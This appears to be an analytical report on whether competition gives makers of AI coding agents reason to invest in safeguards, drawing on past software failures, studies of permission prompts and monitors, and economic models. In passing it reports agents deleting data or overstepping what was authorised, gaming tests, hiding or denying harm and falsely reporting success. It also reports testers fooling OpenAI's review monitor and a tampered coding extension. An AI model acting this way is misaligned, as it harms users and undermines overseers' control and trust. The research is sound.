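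CrowdStrike's shares fell about 11% on the day of the outage, their worst day since November 2022, as Reinicke (2024) reported in *CrowdStrike’s outage was a blessing in disguise for short sellers*. Within five days, the 50 largest shareholders had paper losses of more than $10 billion, according to Struta and Sabater (2024) of S&P Global. The shares kept falling into August but returned to their pre-outage price within about half a year. In November 2026, the company was worth about $235 billion, and 24/7 Wall St. took its record quarter as a sign that it had recovered from the outage.

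Few customers left CrowdStrike after its 2024 outage. In June 2025, almost a year later, CrowdStrike (2025) reported gross retention of 97%, meaning it lost only about 3% of its recurring revenue to customers who left or cut back. Analysts had predicted this within days or weeks of the outage. Claims Journal's *CrowdStrike Earnings to Shed Light on Fallout From Global Windows Outage* (2024) reported that the research firm Bernstein thought replacing CrowdStrike might be even riskier than keeping it. Gulf Business' *CrowdStrike chaos could prompt rethink among customers* reported that JPMorgan's analysts noted the company had taken responsibility, and that other analysts didn't expect competitors to gain much.

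The damage is clearer in new business. The table shows how much CrowdStrike's annual recurring revenue grew each quarter, in millions of dollars. The figures come from its quarterly results or are calculated from the totals and growth rates it reported.

| Quarter ending in | Year before the outage (2023–24) | First year after (2024–25) | Second year after (2025–26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| October | 223 | 153 | 265 |
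| January | 282 | 225 | 331 |
| April | 212 | 194 | about 260 |
| July | 218 | 220 | 333 |
| Total | 935 | 792 | about 1,190 |

CrowdStrike added about $143 million less recurring revenue in the first year after the outage than in the year before. At a gross margin of roughly 78%, that is about $110 million a year in lost profit. If new business would otherwise have grown by 10%, the shortfall was about $237 million, or $185 million a year in profit. Most of this shortfall is not visible in total recurring revenue, which was still 27% higher in October 2024 than a year earlier (CrowdStrike, 2024) because nearly all existing customers kept paying.

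The loss may also have been temporary. To keep its customers, and partly to compensate them, CrowdStrike offered packages that included extra products for a limited time. Customers who received a product free had no reason to buy it that year, which lowered new sales. But according to a summary of a December 2025 earnings call in StatementDog's *CrowdStrike Holdings Inc (CRWD) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, the packages also encouraged customers to adopt Flex, a subscription that lets them spend an agreed sum on any CrowdStrike product. By July 2026, customers with Flex accounted for $2.29 billion of recurring revenue, about twice as much as a year earlier.

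In the quarter that ended in October 2026, CrowdStrike added a record $419 million in recurring revenue, according to secwatch.observer's *CrowdStrike to acquire Zscaler for $43.9B in all-stock deal* (2026). Some of that growth is probably unrelated to how customers judged the outage, since CrowdStrike (2026) had linked its strong previous quarter to wide acceptance that companies adopting AI need security.

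The outage also had direct costs. CrowdStrike spent $75 million, about 3% of its revenue, on legal fees, repairs, testing and related matters in the six months to July 2025. In the same period a year later, the net cost was under $4 million, partly because of a net recovery in the last quarter of that period. Delta Air Lines has sued CrowdStrike for losses that Delta puts at around $500 million.

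CrowdStrike now sends such updates to small groups of computers before releasing them widely, and customers can choose to receive them later. This safety investment involves a tradeoff, because a slower release leaves some customers exposed to new attacks for longer. Releasing updates in stages is an old and well-known precaution, but CrowdStrike hadn't applied it to these updates before the outage. Either the company thought a failure was very unlikely or it expected a failure to do less harm than the delay.

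### SolarWinds

Shares in SolarWinds, which makes software for managing computer networks, fell further and recovered more slowly. In December 2020, the public learned that Russian intelligence had breached the company and hidden malicious code in updates to its Orion product. As many as 18,000 customers had installed the updates, including US government agencies. SolarWinds' shares fell about 17% on the first trading day after the news and were down about 40% within a week.

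Booker (2024) includes SolarWinds in an event study of ten companies and reports significant share-price changes after their breaches. The result is weak evidence about a typical failure, because Booker chose notable incidents.

Most of SolarWinds' customers stayed too. The share that renewed their maintenance contracts fell from just over 90% to just under 90% in 2021 and later recovered. Revenue was about $719 million in both 2021 and 2022, roughly what the same business had earned in 2020. The hack may have slowed SolarWinds' growth, but the company was also mature and was moving customers from one-time licenses to subscriptions, which temporarily lowers revenue.

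SolarWinds gave customers free help upgrading its Orion software and paid $26 million to settle a shareholder lawsuit. The US Securities and Exchange Commission also sued the company and its head of security in 2023, but a judge dismissed most of the case in 2024 and the agency dropped the rest in 2025.

The company expected to spend $20 million to $25 million a year on better security, about 3% of its revenue. It began building each release in several separate systems and comparing the results, so an intruder would have to corrupt all of them in the same way to go unnoticed. These changes were substantial, though less drastic than the decisions by Microsoft in 2002 and Zoom in 2020 to put security work ahead of new features. Fear of losing customers was only one possible motive, since the company also faced lawsuits, government investigations and the possible loss of government contracts.

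### LastPass

LastPass stores its customers' passwords in encrypted vaults. It disclosed an intrusion in August 2022 and admitted in December that hackers had copied customers' vaults. At the time, it had more than 30 million users and about 100,000 business customers. Private investors owned the company, so it had no share price to study. It doesn't publish renewal rates, so outsiders can't say how many customers it lost.

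An individual can switch password managers in an afternoon, so in this respect LastPass is a better match for coding agents than CrowdStrike. But customers who left LastPass also had to change every password they had stored, because hackers could keep guessing the password to a stolen vault for years. In 2025, American investigators linked the theft of about $150 million in cryptocurrency to the stolen vaults. Victims who lose money years after a breach may never connect the loss to the vendor, and the same can happen when a coding agent writes a security hole.

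After its breach, LastPass required longer master passwords and made its encryption harder to break by guessing. Longer passwords are a daily inconvenience for users, so LastPass did give up some ease of use for safety. Customers sued the company, and Britain's data-protection regulator fined it £1.2 million in 2025. LastPass was still in business three years after the breach, even though its main product is keeping passwords safe.

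### Do rivals make vendors fix flaws faster?

Patching speed is another way to test whether competition encourages care. In *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010) studied flaws that several vendors' products shared, with the number of vendors varying from flaw to flaw. Comparing vendors in crowded markets with vendors in concentrated ones would be misleading, because their products also differ in complexity and in how often hackers attack them. Studying shared flaws avoided much of this problem.

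Arora and colleagues separated companies that competed in the same market from companies that shared the flaw but sold something else. A rival that patches first may win customers from a slower vendor. A company in another market can't take those customers, but its patch can still reveal the flaw to hackers and force everyone else to hurry. If vendors responded only to this exposure, rivals and non-rivals would have the same effect. They found evidence for both the direct effect of rivals and the indirect effect of non-rivals, so vendors seem to respond to more than the threat of losing customers.

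*The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security* (Jo, 2024) found that web browser vendors patched faster between 2007 and 2016 when the market was more concentrated, although this effect weakened when one vendor became too dominant. Browsers are free and earn money from advertising, so their makers compete on quality rather than price. The finding is consistent with the earlier numerical example, in which a seller was most careful under moderate competition. However, vendors with more users might have patched faster because they earned more from keeping those users, regardless of what their rivals did.

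Coding agents often share flaws as well, because several tool vendors can offer the same model. If a Claude model tends to delete folders without checking them, Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Claude Code may all need a safeguard, and the first to add one could embarrass the others. But a vendor could patch known flaws quickly and still spend too little on finding flaws before release. Overeager behavior is also harder to patch than an ordinary bug, since no single faulty line of code causes it.

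### How well these cases fit coding agents

Customers can leave a coding agent more easily than they could leave CrowdStrike or SolarWinds. CrowdStrike's Falcon software runs on every computer in a company, and removing it carelessly could leave the company open to attack. Developers at small companies have changed coding agents within weeks. CrowdStrike's high retention therefore doesn't show that a coding-agent vendor would keep its customers after a comparable failure.

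CrowdStrike's new business fell by 15% in a year, and the drop was easy to see because the company had been adding a fairly steady amount each quarter. The same loss would be hard to detect at a coding-agent vendor growing as fast as Replit did in 2025.

When 8.5 million computers crashed within hours of the same update, nobody could plausibly say that each customer had made a mistake. Coding agents usually harm one customer at a time, which makes it easier to blame that customer, as many readers did after the PocketOS and Claude Code accidents. If an agent destroyed one customer's data every day for three years, it would cause more than a thousand accidents, and most of them would probably never make the news.

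Customers could be either more or less forgiving when a failure involves no attacker. SolarWinds could blame a foreign intelligence service, while a vendor whose agent deletes a database has no outsider to blame. However, one analyst told reporters that a hack would have been more worrying than CrowdStrike's faulty update. Customers may see an accident as a mistake the vendor can fix and a breach as a sign of deeper weakness.

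Because of these differences, the possible penalties vary widely. If a vendor worth $9 billion, like Replit in March 2026, lost 0.6% of its value after an accident, as the software makers in Telang and Wattal's study did, it would lose $54 million. If it lost 11%, as CrowdStrike did on the first day, it would lose $990 million. A safeguard that lowered the chance of an accident from 10% to 4% would be worth about $3 million to the vendor in the first case and $59 million in the second. The lower figure could underestimate the penalty for a company that depends on one product, since a flaw in Windows or Office threatens only part of Microsoft's business. The higher figure may be an overestimate even for a serious accident, because CrowdStrike's shares recovered and few accidents with coding agents will be as public as its outage.

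## Does making a coding agent safer make it less useful?

How much a vendor will spend on a safeguard depends partly on how it affects the product. The safeguard's full cost, *C*, includes sales lost because users find the agent slower or more annoying. A safeguard that makes the agent more reliable wins sales, so a vendor has a reason to pay for it even if its customers never think about accidents. In theory, then, competition should underfund only the safeguards that make the agent worse to use.

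| Safeguard | What the user gives up | What the user gains besides safety |
|---|---|---|
| Permission prompts | Time and attention | A chance to redirect the agent |
| Refusals | Some legitimate work | Little |
| Slower releases | Weeks or months with a better product | Fewer bugs at launch |
| Sandbox | Setup time and some network access | Fewer prompts |
| Following instructions closely | Little | Results closer to the request |
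| Honest reports of failure | Little | Less time lost on broken work |
| Reversible actions | Some storage | Freedom to experiment |

The table is only a rough guide, because how much a safeguard reduces an agent's usefulness depends on its design. A refusal that offers a safer way to do the job hinders the user much less than one that ends the task.

### What permission prompts cost

Suppose a developer answers 100 permission prompts a day and spends ten seconds on each. At $100 an hour, that time costs about $28 a day. If the prompts prevent a $100,000 loss that would otherwise have a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each day, they save an average of $10 a day, and the developer would do better to turn them off. The prompts are worth keeping if the chance is higher than about 1 in 3,600, or one such loss in roughly 14 years of working days.

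This example overstates the value of prompts because it assumes they always prevent the loss. The paid testers in Anthropic's experiment caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands. At that rate, the prompts would save more than they cost only if the agent attempted a $100,000 mistake at least about once every two years. The testers also grew less attentive during a session, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so a developer who sees 100 prompts a day may hardly read the later ones. However, the testers weren't working on their own projects and might have been more careful if they had been.

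Many users avoid permission prompts. By Anthropic's count, 62% have turned off permission checks at some point or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. Almost half of command-line users have written rules that approve some commands in advance. Many of these rules let the agent run any Python program, which is almost the same as letting it do anything.

OpenAI found similar habits among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority allowed every command beginning with "python". One settings file gave Codex permanent approval to start another copy of itself with its protections off.

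Permission prompts can also fail because they don't explain what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking for permission, and in 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any command.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security incidents or risky practices did this more often, perhaps because heavy users both hear about more problems and get tired of answering more prompts. The sample came from social media and a paid survey site,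 so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

This makes it hard to infer much from users' decisions to turn prompts off. A developer who values safety highly could still decide that 100 interruptions a day are a poor way to get it. Users do take some questions seriously. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code submits for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A vendor might therefore get more safety from one question about a plan than from dozens about individual commands.

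### Replacing prompts with quieter checks

Vendors have put a lot of work into safeguards that interrupt people less. Anthropic's sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%. In the example above, this would lower the daily cost from $28 to about $4.50. The remaining prompts would then be worth answering even if they prevented a $100,000 loss only once in 22,500 days. Zed, which makes a code editor, describes approving each action by hand as tedious, and now sandboxes its agent's terminal and web-fetching tools by default.

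Sandboxes can also create new annoyances. Some scan the user's files before every command, and on certain computers the scan can hang, so even trivial commands never finish. A frustrated user may then turn the sandbox off and end up with less protection than the prompts gave.

OpenAI runs its coding agent, Codex, in a sandbox and uses a second AI agent, called Auto-review, to judge requests to act outside it. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no approval. Under the old system, each of the other 720 would have interrupted someone. Auto-review approved 713 of them and rejected seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the rejections, so it had to stop and ask a person only three times.

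In tests with invented cases, Auto-review rejected 90.3% of overeager actions. But OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands. It also doesn't check what the agent does inside the sandbox, so the agent could delete the wrong file in the project folder without review.

Anthropic's auto mode shows more directly how a vendor trades safety against convenience. Anthropic reports that the fast first stage of its classifier wrongly blocks 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of real overeager ones. A second stage then looks more closely at whatever the first one flagged, which reduces wrongly blocked harmless actions to 0.4% but raises missed overeager ones to 17%.

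Anthropic chose the less annoying version. This is consistent with competition underfunding safeguards that slow users down, but the choice could be safer if the stricter version would drive users to turn off all checks. The estimates of missed actions also rest on only 52 cases.

Some evidence from real use suggests that less intrusive checks can be safer than approval prompts. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. It found serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, though, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The comparison also provides little information about unflagged sessions.

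### Does a more cautious agent finish less work?

An agent that often stops to ask might be safer only because it does less. In May 2026, Qu and colleagues released the overeager-action benchmark, which allows a partial check. It has 500 harmless scenarios, each with at least one tempting action that the user hasn't authorized. To ensure that the scenarios could distinguish caution from recklessness, they kept only those in which a scripted cautious agent took fewer unauthorized actions than a scripted reckless one. They then tested four agents with various models in about 7,500 runs.

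On the three models that all four agents shared, OpenHands, an open-source agent that the researchers describe as asking before it continues, had much lower rates of overeager behavior. It also completed slightly more tasks:

| Agent | Runs with an overeager action, by model | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 0.2–4.5% | 74.8% |
| Codex | 5.4–13.5% | 73.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.0–13.1% | 71.6% |
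| Claude Code | 11.8–27.7% | 69.9% |

These figures make OpenHands look slightly better than it is. The researchers gave it ten minutes per task and the others five, and excluded its runs that timed out. On two of the models, this removed 27 of 1,000 runs. If the same share timed out on the third model, counting all the timed-out runs as failures would lower OpenHands' completion rate to about 73%, slightly below Codex's but still above the other two agents'. The benchmark doesn't measure how long users would wait or how many questions they would have to answer, which would matter most to a buyer.

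Spelling out what the agent may do takes almost no effort, but the benefit is uncertain. Claude Code's rate rose from 0.0% to 17.1% when the researchers removed the statement of what was authorized, but that result came from only 76 paired scenarios, run with a Chinese model, GLM-4.6. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate rose from 3.9% to 15.8%. In the full benchmark, where the wording, files and distractions also varied, the difference with GLM-4.6 was only 2.6 percentage points. A vendor that prompted users to state their limits might therefore prevent fewer accidents than the smaller experiment suggests.

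*SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study also from May, tested four agents with five models each. The agents took overeager actions in 19.51% of 10,000 runs on harmless tasks. This isn't an estimate of the rate in ordinary work, because the test system favored the types of scenario that had already produced overeager actions, while still sampling the others. It also added mild pressure, such as a demonstration due in five minutes. Some of the added phrases, such as an invitation to clean up anything else, arguably authorized part of what the agents then did.

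The choice of agent framework, or harness, explained 56.1% of the variation attributable to the products, the choice of model explained 20.8%, and particular combinations of the two explained the remaining 23.1%. With the model GLM-5, for example, the rate was 8.0% in Claude Code and 57.2% in OpenHands. Like the first benchmark, this suggests that a tool vendor's design choices matter a great deal, even if it uses another company's model.

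But the two studies differ on which design is safer. OpenHands did best in the first benchmark and worst in SNARE, where its average rate was 36.2% and the other agents' averages were between 11.2% and 16.1%. This is probably because SNARE also counted any unrequested addition or deletion of a file. The predefined traps alone caught an average of only 1.6% to 6.5% of runs as testing went on, so many of SNARE's cases may involve stray files that a user wouldn't mind. SNARE logged whether each task succeeded, but the paper gives no completion rates, so it can't show whether the safer combinations were less useful.

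A better way to measure the tradeoff is to add a safeguard to one agent and leave everything else the same. *AgentGuard* (Dai and Wang, 2026) did this with Claude Code and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It turned 461 records of past failures into 15 sets of instructions, and the agent loads only those relevant to its current job. Each instruction covers when it applies, what to avoid, any exceptions and what to do instead. For example, the agent must not change a failing test to make it pass unless the user asked to change the test.

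The instructions reduced the share of runs with abnormal behavior, such as editing unrelated files or ignoring a failed check, from 69.0% to 26.7%. They also raised the share of tasks completed successfully from 21.7% to 35.0%, while costs rose by only 2.5%. Every task included a step meant to cause trouble, such as an unsafe request or a missing file, so instructions about handling trouble were unusually likely to help. The main drawback was that the agent sometimes refused legitimate work.

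*OSGuard* (2026) tested a blunter safeguard on an agent that operates ordinary desktop programs, and it did less well. The share of runs that reached the goal but broke a safety condition fell from 37.8% to 33.3%, while the share that succeeded safely stayed at 62.2%. The safeguard corrected one unsafe run, stopped another, and stopped one that would have succeeded safely. Three changed runs are too few to establish a general tradeoff between safety and success, but they show that a safeguard can prevent harm without making the product more useful.

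Capability and caution can also improve together, as the low cheating rates of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in Gray Swan's tracker suggest.

### Safeguards that users want anyway

Some safeguards could increase sales by making users willing to hand over more work. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, most wanted more reliable work. More than half of the responses also included requests for agents whose actions are limited, easy to observe or reversible. A vendor that charges by usage could earn more from developers who delegate more work. However, the survey recorded only stated preferences, and respondents didn't have to pay for these features.

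Early, honest reports of failure would save users time. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,184 failed runs by three agents on command-line tasks. Half of the runs had gone decisively wrong by step 7, were past recovery by about step 12 and showed visible signs of failure only by about step 16. Most errors began with a mistaken belief about the situation. An agent that checked its assumptions at step 8 could often still fix the problem, and one that reported failure at step 12 would save the user several useless steps. The models date from 2025, so the exact timing has probably changed.

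But a safeguard that improves the product may still be unprofitable if buyers don't notice the improvement. During a short trial, an agent that falsely claims success can look better than one that reports it is stuck. Wang and colleagues found that some models often omitted or denied the harm they had done. Competing companies could therefore underinvest in honest reporting even though users want it. An undo button is easier to sell because a customer can try it on the first day.

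### What earlier software companies gave up

Software companies faced the same choice between speed and safety long before coding agents. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2006) models a company that can release a product early with more bugs or later with fewer. Writing a patch costs about the same whether ten people install it or ten million, so the larger the market, the more the company gains by releasing early and patching later. A carmaker has less reason to do this because it must repair each faulty car separately.

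Suppose a patch costs $1 million and an early release earns an extra $20 per customer. With 10,000 customers, releasing early earns $200,000, which is less than the patch costs, so the company should fix the bug first. With 10 million, it earns $200 million, so the company should release right away. Early release can also benefit society because customers get to use the product sooner. In the basic model, a monopolist releases later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. The argument for releasing early and patching later is weaker for coding agents, because a patch can't restore a database that an agent has already deleted.

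In 2001, the Code Red and Nimda worms spread through Microsoft's web-server software, and the research firm Gartner advised companies hit by both to look for alternatives immediately. In January 2002, Bill Gates told employees to choose security whenever it conflicted with adding features. About 8,500 people working on Windows then paused work on new features and spent roughly two months on security training, code reviews and repairs, at an estimated cost of $100 million. The work also helped delay Windows Server 2003.

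The new product needed 24 serious security fixes after release, while Windows 2000 had needed 62 over a comparable period. Microsoft's revenue rose from $28.4 billion in the 2002 fiscal year to $36.8 billion in 2004. The security work evidently didn't do the company much damage, though this doesn't prove that it paid for itself. Its direct cost was less than 0.4% of one year's revenue, and most Windows customers had no easy alternative while they waited. A small vendor of coding agents would take a bigger risk by stopping for two months.

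Windows Vista, which reached consumers in January 2007, inconvenienced users for longer. They had to give approval before programs made changes that required administrator rights, and many complained about the prompts, which Apple mocked in a television advertisement. A Microsoft manager later said that the company had meant to annoy users so that software makers would stop demanding administrator rights they didn't need. This seems to have partly worked, since the number of programs that triggered the prompts fell sharply during Vista's first years.

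Many businesses skipped Vista and kept Windows XP. The prompts were only one possible reason, since Vista also ran slowly on older computers and didn't work with some existing hardware and software. Microsoft reduced the number of prompts in Windows 7, which came out in 2009 and sold more than 240 million licenses in its first year. Windows 7 improved on Vista in many other ways, so its success is weak evidence that the prompts had hurt Vista's sales. Microsoft's decision to reduce them does suggest that the company thought they were hurting the product.

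In April 2020, Zoom stopped developing new features for 90 days and moved its engineers to security and privacy work. The pandemic had raised its daily meeting participants from about 10 million to more than 200 million in three months. Strangers were breaking into meetings, Zoom had exaggerated the strength of its encryption, and New York City's schools had told teachers to stop using it. Zoom strengthened its encryption. It also turned on passwords and waiting rooms by default, which made meetings slightly harder to join.

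New York's schools allowed Zoom again in May. Zoom's revenue in the quarter ending in July was $664 million, more than four times what it was a year earlier. The pandemic explains most of this growth, and Zoom might have grown even faster with new features, because Microsoft and Google were improving their rival products. Still, a 90-day feature freeze is easier for a vendor to accept than a prompt that annoys users every day. Zoom resumed feature development in July, while Microsoft kept Vista's prompts at full strength for almost three years before reducing them.

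## Does competition raise or lower safety spending when others bear the harm?

Microsoft and Zoom delayed new features to protect users who could, in principle, leave. A company has less reason to do this when the people it might harm aren't its customers. In recent economic models of AI safety, adding rivals tends to lower each company's safety spending. The effect is fairly mild when the competing companies bear the harm from their own accidents, and much more worrying when everyone bears it.

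### When the competing firms pay for accidents

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a single AI provider that serves several competing firms. An accident damages the reputation of the firm that used the AI or leads to fines for it, but does not directly harm the provider. Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. In the coding market, the provider could be Anthropic, and the firms could be Cursor, GitHub Copilot and other tools that pay to use its models.

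The companies act in this order:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to give its AI model.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the fee for access.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add for its own product.
4. The firms decide how much to produce, and prices adjust to demand.

Tsoy measures safety training by the amount of data collected for it. With *k* units of training, a firm's accident costs per unit sold are *b*/*k*^*β*. Here *b* is the accident cost with only one unit of training, and *β* describes how quickly accidents become rarer as training increases. Each unit of training costs *λ*, and *A* is the profit a firm loses when its cost per unit sold rises by one dollar. The firm therefore chooses *k* to make *Ab*/*k*^*β* + *λk* as small as possible. It stops when another unit of training would save exactly what it costs, which happens at

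*k* = (*βbA*/*λ*)^(1/(1 + *β*)).

A firm buys more training when accidents cost it more, when its profit depends heavily on its costs, or when training is cheap. Competition enters through *A*:

*A* = 2(2 + *γ*(*m* − 2))*Mq* / ((2 − *γ*)(2 + *γ*(*m* − 1))), where *q* = (1 − *a* − *w*) / (2 + *γ*(*m* − 1)).

In these formulas, *m* is the number of firms, *M* is the number of consumers, and *q* is what each firm sells per consumer. Product similarity, *γ*, runs from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Consumers would pay at most 1 for a first unit. Producing it costs *a* with a perfectly trained AI model, plus *w* for computing.

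Suppose *β* is 1, *b*/*λ* is 10, *γ* is 0.5, *M* is 1,000 and 1 − *a* − *w* is 0.5, and the provider does no extra training. With two firms, *q* is 0.2 and *A* is about 213, so *k* is the square root of 2,133, or about 46. With five firms, *q* falls to 0.125, *A* to about 146 and *k* to about 38. The provider's basic model supplies one of these units, and each firm buys the rest. The table compares the firms' choices with two other levels that Tsoy derives:

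| Units of safety training per firm | Two firms | Five firms |
|---|---|---|
| What each firm chooses | 46.2 | 38.2 |
| What would maximize the industry's total profit | 40.0 | 25.0 |
| What would maximize total profit plus consumers' benefit | 52.9 | 39.5 |

Each firm chooses less training when it has more rivals, because it sells less and so gains less from a saving on each sale. But the firms still choose more training than they would if they decided together, because a firm with lower accident costs can take sales from its rivals. Those sales are a gain for the firm but not for the industry as a whole.

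In this example, competition also brings firms closer to the level of training that would be best for the market. Two firms choose 13% too little training and five choose 3% too little, but more than seven would choose too much. However, Tsoy's main measure of welfare leaves out the harm that accidents do directly to consumers, so the best level is probably higher than the table suggests.

The total number of accidents can still rise sharply. With five firms instead of two, there are 21% more accidents per unit sold and total sales are 56% higher, so there are almost twice as many accidents. Consumers do get more of the product at a lower price.

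Making the products more alike has a less consistent effect. With five firms, *k* falls from 50 when the products are unrelated to about 37 when *γ* is 0.8, then rises very slightly as competition for customers begins to outweigh the loss of profit.

### Why the provider may do too little

The provider gains from safety only because firms will pay more for access to a safer AI model. It pays for the training before it bargains with them over the fee. If bargaining gives the provider half of the gain from safety, it has still paid the full cost of the training.

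Suppose there are five firms, training costs the provider and the firms the same, and the fee is a fixed subscription. The provider's data is less relevant to each firm's work, so *n* units of its training replace only √*n* units of a firm's own. The industry would do best if the provider's model had 6.25 units of training, which would spare each firm 2.5 units. A provider that receives half the gain would stop at about 1.6 units. The firms would all be better off if they paid it to do more, but each bargains separately and has no reason to pay for the others' benefit.

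The provider's underinvestment doesn't necessarily make the products less safe. When the provider trains its model more, each firm cuts its own training by an equivalent amount, so its product ends up exactly as safe as before. Underinvestment wastes money because five firms repeat similar work, but it causes extra accidents only if the provider would otherwise have trained the model beyond the level the firms choose for themselves. The provider is more likely to exceed that level when it serves many firms, since one round of training benefits them all. If the same logic holds for coding agents, Cursor might respond to a more cautious Claude model by loosening its own harness.

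Tsoy also finds that the provider invests more when it charges a subscription than when it charges by the amount of text processed, because usage fees raise the firms' costs and reduce their sales. Tool vendors usually pay for AI models by usage, which is the less favorable case.

### How well this fits coding tools

Tsoy assumes that more safety training never makes an AI model less useful. The assumption is reasonable for training an agent to follow instructions closely, but not for permission prompts or refusals, which can drive customers away. A vendor would spend less on those than the formula predicts.

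The formula also includes only accident costs that reach the firm. If nine-tenths of the damage from a tool vendor's accidents fell on other people, *b*/*λ* would drop from 10 to 1. With five firms, *k* would fall from 38 to 12, and accidents per unit sold would roughly triple. A vendor that customers rarely blame for accidents is in a similar position.

Another difficulty is that the largest vendors now train the AI model and sell the tool. When a safer model makes Claude Code more attractive, Anthropic keeps the whole gain because it doesn't have to bargain with a separate model supplier. But the same model also improves Cursor and Copilot, which pay to use it. An integrated vendor might therefore prefer to put safeguards in its own tool, where rivals can't use them. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, doesn't protect people who use Claude through another company's tool.

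Tsoy also assumes that the firms are alike and that access to AI doesn't let one drive out the rest. The coding market is less stable, since Cursor lost a third of its share of developers within months. Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophes. The results are most useful for routine accidents, such as a deleted folder, where the company that sold the tool eventually bears the cost.

### Harm to people outside the sale

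Before coding agents existed, three OpenAI researchers explained in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) why AI companies might neglect people who aren't their customers. They compare the problem to a car with faulty brakes, which endangers pedestrians as well as the driver. Drivers can put pressure on the carmaker by buying another brand next time, which pedestrians can't do because they aren't its customers. The researchers expect companies to spend too little on preventing such harm unless something else makes them pay for it.

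Insecure software written by a coding agent can harm people who never chose the agent. Security researchers have found that anyone on the internet could read the databases of some applications built with AI agents, because nobody had set proper access rules. The people whose names, messages or addresses were in those databases often had no way of knowing that an agent had written the application. They could stop using the application, but that would barely affect the agent's vendor.

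The vendor of a coding agent may bear little of the harm from a leak. In an invented example, an application holds personal data on 5,000 people, and a leak would cost them $20 each, or $100,000 in total. The application's owner would lose $5,000 in business, and the agent's vendor would lose $200 because a few people would trace the leak to its product. A $1,000 security check would lower the chance of a leak by 10 percentage points. The check is worth $10,000 to the people in the database, $500 to the owner and $20 to the vendor. Neither company would pay for it, although its total benefit is about ten times its cost.

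More competition between vendors wouldn't correct this, because the application's owner would still be the one choosing the agent. If the check made the agent slower or more expensive, the owner might even switch to a vendor that left it out.

Attackers can also turn a coding tool against the people who rely on it. In July 2025, someone tampered with a release of Amazon's Q coding extension, inserting instructions to delete files and cloud resources. Amazon said the tampering didn't affect any customer's resources. The exposed users could switch to another tool, but if the instructions had worked, the damage might have spread to those users' own customers, who had no dealings with Amazon's tool.

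Askell and colleagues describe harms that would be even harder to make a company pay for. Some are spread so thinly that nobody can trace them to one product. Some are larger than any company or insurer could pay for, so companies give the worst outcomes less weight than they should. Others fall on future generations, who can't complain or switch to a competitor.

### When everyone bears the harm

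A large enough disaster would hurt the companies themselves along with everyone else, but two recent papers explain why that risk may not make them careful.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could match or surpass people at a wide range of mental work. Each company divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of finishing first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but slows the company down. When more companies share the same total resources, each devotes a larger fraction to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

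The most surprising result is that, above a critical number of companies, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. Below that number, achieving AGI is worth more to a company than it expects to lose from a disaster. Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the economists work, quotes Dziuda's explanation that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

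Suppose winning a race is worth 100 to a company if all goes well, but racing carries a 30% chance of a disaster that costs every company 300, whoever wins. The expected value of winning is 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300 = −20, so each company would prefer that nobody raced. But if a rival is going to race anyway, a company that stays out has an expected loss of 90. If it enters with an even chance of winning, it also has an expected gain of 0.5 × 0.7 × 100 = 35, which reduces its expected loss to 55, so it enters.

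A worse disaster wouldn't necessarily change the company's decision. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that when competitors choose the timing of AI releases, a loss they would all suffer cancels out as each one compares its options. In the example, if the disaster cost 3,000, the company would expect to lose 865 by entering and 900 by staying out, so entering would still be better by 35.

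But the loss cancels out only if the company's own decision leaves the risk unchanged. Suppose its entry raised the chance of disaster from 30% to 35%. If a disaster meant a loss of 300, the company would still enter, because it would expect to lose about 73 by entering and 90 by staying out. If a disaster meant a loss of 3,000, it would stay out, because it would expect to lose about 1,018 by entering and 900 by staying out. The decision therefore depends on whether each company thinks it can make the outcome noticeably safer or more dangerous. A leading developer has more reason to think so than a small one, although it may also be more confident that its own presence makes the race safer.

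In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner. It can raise or lower the chance of disaster, depending on whether the number of competitors is above or below the critical number. With few competitors, companies may use some of the extra resources to make their systems safer.

An accidental deletion is different from the disasters in this model, because Cursor's rivals don't lose data when a Cursor agent wipes a database. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are also trying to build much more powerful AI, and they use coding agents to do it. A safeguard that slows an agent down may therefore slow their research as well as reduce their sales. A vendor that only sells coding tools would have less reason to remove it.

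### Releasing early or waiting

In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study release timing rather than safety spending. Two companies each have a product that may be unsafe, and each can release it immediately or test it first and release it a period later. An immediate release reveals whether the product is safe, and the company can withdraw it if it isn't. An unsafe product does more harm to society than the company has to pay for.

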